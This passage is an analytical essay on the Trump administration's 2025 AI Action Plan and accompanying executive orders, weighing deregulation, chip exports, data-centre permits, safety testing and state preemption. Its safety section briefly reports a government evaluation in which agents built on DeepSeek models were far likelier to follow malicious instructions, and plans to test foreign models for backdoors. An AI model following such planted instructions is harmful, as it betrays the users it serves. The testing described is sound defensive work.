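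AI companies had an interest in promoting the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration to say that "America Must Win the AI War". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) called the race a myth that keeps Trump from regulating AI as much as he should. "Myth" seems too strong after DeepSeek, but American safety rules wouldn't necessarily let Chinese developers win just because they are close.

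The administration's chip policy is harder to reconcile with the race. Advanced chips are probably what Chinese developers lack most, and the plan calls for stricter enforcement of the export controls that limit their supply. Yet in the same month the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this decision upset Washington's security experts. In December 2025, Trump also agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

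Officials argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, which may be true. But a government willing to take that risk for Nvidia's sales could presumably also have accepted a few weeks of testing.

### The pillars and the orders

The White House divided the plan into three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each of the three orders carries out part of one pillar.

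The innovation pillar mostly removes rules. It calls for the White House science office to ask businesses which federal regulations hinder AI, and for the budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, review the investigations it began under Biden and seek to undo past settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the commission cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. This approach most benefits AI developers and the businesses that use their products.

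The plan also includes measures to help small companies and universities. A start-up that needs a lot of computing often has to sign a long contract with a big cloud company. The White House proposed to help develop a market where it could buy computing at short notice or in advance, as traders buy oil. The plan also favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers find these useful, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released, and the plan lets developers decide whether to release them.

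The order on "woke AI" belongs to the innovation pillar. It requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Digital Watch's *Trump pushes for ‘anti-woke’ AI in US government contracts* reports that vendors may still sell models that promote diversity programmes, but must disclose any partisan perspective built into them.

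The order works through government purchasing and has little clear benefit for industry. Every vendor takes on some paperwork, and the only companies likely to benefit are those whose chatbots already suit the administration. The order matters for the argument about safety because it shows that Trump was willing to put conditions on how a model behaves. Those conditions cover political bias but not whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

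The infrastructure pillar offers much more than Trump gave Stargate in January. It recommends exempting many data centres from detailed environmental review, finding federal land for them and keeping old power plants open. It also recommends exploring a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act that would let builders start work in streams and wetlands without first notifying officials, leaving neighbours to bear much of the burden.

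Trump's order on permits put much of this into effect. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support, such as loans, grants or tax incentives, to qualifying projects. A sponsor can qualify by committing at least $500 million, so the order mainly helps very large builders. The money must come from funds Congress has already approved.

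The order also revoked Biden's order on data centres, as Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) notes, and with it his conditions for building them on federal land. The plan recommends new security standards for data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies, but commercial data centres on federal land may also hold model weights worth stealing.

Export promotion is the main industrial measure in the plan's international pillar. Under Trump's order, the Commerce Department selects groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips, models, software and applications. The Export-Import Bank and other federal lenders can then help finance the deals. VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*, a US government editorial, presented the order as support for the American AI industry. Nvidia and the large cloud companies are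 best placed to benefit, because few others can supply a large part of the package.

The benefits to foreign governments are less clear. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes the criticism in its title, but also describes American open models as a possible opportunity for countries such as Britain. The plan calls for allies to adopt American export controls and suggests tariffs on allies that undercut those controls.

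### What the plan offers on safety

The plan contains more on safety than readers would expect from its critics' headlines. About fifteen of its recommendations, roughly one in six, deal with evaluating models, understanding how they work or preventing biological attacks. One of these recommendations appears twice, word for word.

The White House accepted that the most powerful models may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, work with developers to test leading models for these risks. The centre would also look for backdoors in foreign models, and federal agencies would try to hire leading researchers.

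Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put this passage first among the plan's strengths, but warned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* likewise called the testing important, and noted that an earlier National Security Memorandum on AI contained a similar provision. It added that language models pose different biological risks from models built for biology, so a test designed for one could easily miss the dangers of the other.

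Developers can decline a partnership. The centre needed no one's consent to test Chinese open models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's. Software agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. The finding is useful, but American companies had no reason to object to it. A poor result for an American model shortly before its release would be harder to deal with, and the plan gives officials no power to act on one.

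Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio admitted that even engineers often cannot explain why an AI model produced a particular output. They recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. Their reason was mostly military, since commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The research could protect civilians just as well, but the plan gives it no budget or deadline.

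The plan's biosecurity section has the firmest wording. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would probably still need to order synthetic DNA. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". The requirement would apply to laboratories, not AI developers, and would not cover private buyers who receive no federal money. Trump had ordered a revision of the federal screening framework in May 2025, but officials missed the August deadline.

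The three orders that Trump signed with the plan gave binding instructions on the first day for measures that helped companies build and sell, but none dealt with the safety measures on evaluation, interpretability or biosecurity. The centre didn't need an order to keep testing models, because its voluntary agreements already allowed it to.

### Deregulation, favours or state control

The administration argues that the United States will win the AI race by regulating less. The plan cites Vice President JD Vance's argument that heavy regulation would paralyse the technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents". But it also describes the United States as the current world leader in models, data-centre construction and chip performance. American companies had kept that lead through almost fifteen months of the Biden order, which is evidence against the administration's argument, although the order's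 heaviest rules never came into force.

Critics saw the plan as a handover to the largest companies. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, listed ethics and safety among the things left behind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) made a similar complaint. Risse, in *America’s AI Action Plan*, wrote with some sarcasm that readers would like the plan if they thought AI was "safely left to Big Tech".

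The critics are right about the binding measures but less so about the plan as a whole, because its passages on open models and cheaper computing would help the large companies' competitors. Those passages, however, mostly direct officials to hold meetings and work with industry, while the permits order could provide loans and grants to anyone with $500 million to spend.

They may also be right about some of what followed. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use government scientific data and supercomputers for AI research. The plan's proposals on datasets had prepared for it. Nesbit, in *The Great AI Sellout*, objected that the programme effectively privatises public data for corporate gain. Whether it does depends on who gets access to the data and who owns the discoveries.

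Alondra Nelson, the former Biden adviser, argued in 2026 that the policy is heavy state control presented as deregulation. Much of the government's conduct supports her argument. The plan asked the Commerce Department to get taxpayers a better return on federal money for chip factories, and a month later the government turned grants to Intel into a stake of roughly 10% in the company. The government also takes a share of Nvidia's sales to China, sets political conditions for the chatbots it buys and presses allies to copy its export controls.

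Nelson's description fits chips better than models, however. In July 2025, a developer that didn't sell to the government could release almost any model without federal approval. Trump increased the state's control over where chips go and who profits from them, while reducing its oversight of what models can do.

This makes the lack of safety rules harder to excuse. The Trump administration interfered with business when it wanted money or political neutrality, so its choice not to require safety tests reflected its priorities rather than a principle that government should never interfere.

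### State laws and Congress

With few federal rules left to remove, the administration turned to state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July, three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The plan took a softer line. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws but didn't define the word, so a state would have to guess which laws might cost it funding.

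Republican leaders then tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that kept them. In a student newspaper column, *Trump’s AI executive order is about ‘wokeness,’ not national security*, Barry (2026) argued that Trump's chip exports undercut his use of competition with adversaries to justify the order. The order's criticism of a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination gives some support to Barry's title.

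An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and the president can withhold money only where Congress has given him that discretion. But the threat may work without a court victory if legislators drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of broadband funding, which was the main money at stake.

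Preemption could damage safety more than anything in the plan, because states had started to replace what Trump revoked. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Companies can fairly complain that complying with fifty different state laws would be expensive. A federal law with equally strong duties would solve that problem. Banning state laws without replacing them would leave the public with only the companies' promises.

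Only Congress can create a regulator with lasting power over private developers. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order, but enforcement would be far stronger. A company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company with revenue of $13 billion a year takes in about $36 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 3% of its revenue, and the bill's ban on releasing the model would matter more.

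Other members of Congress introduced bills in 2026 that would create a federal regulator for AI, but none had become law by early December. Trump could veto any that reached him, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.
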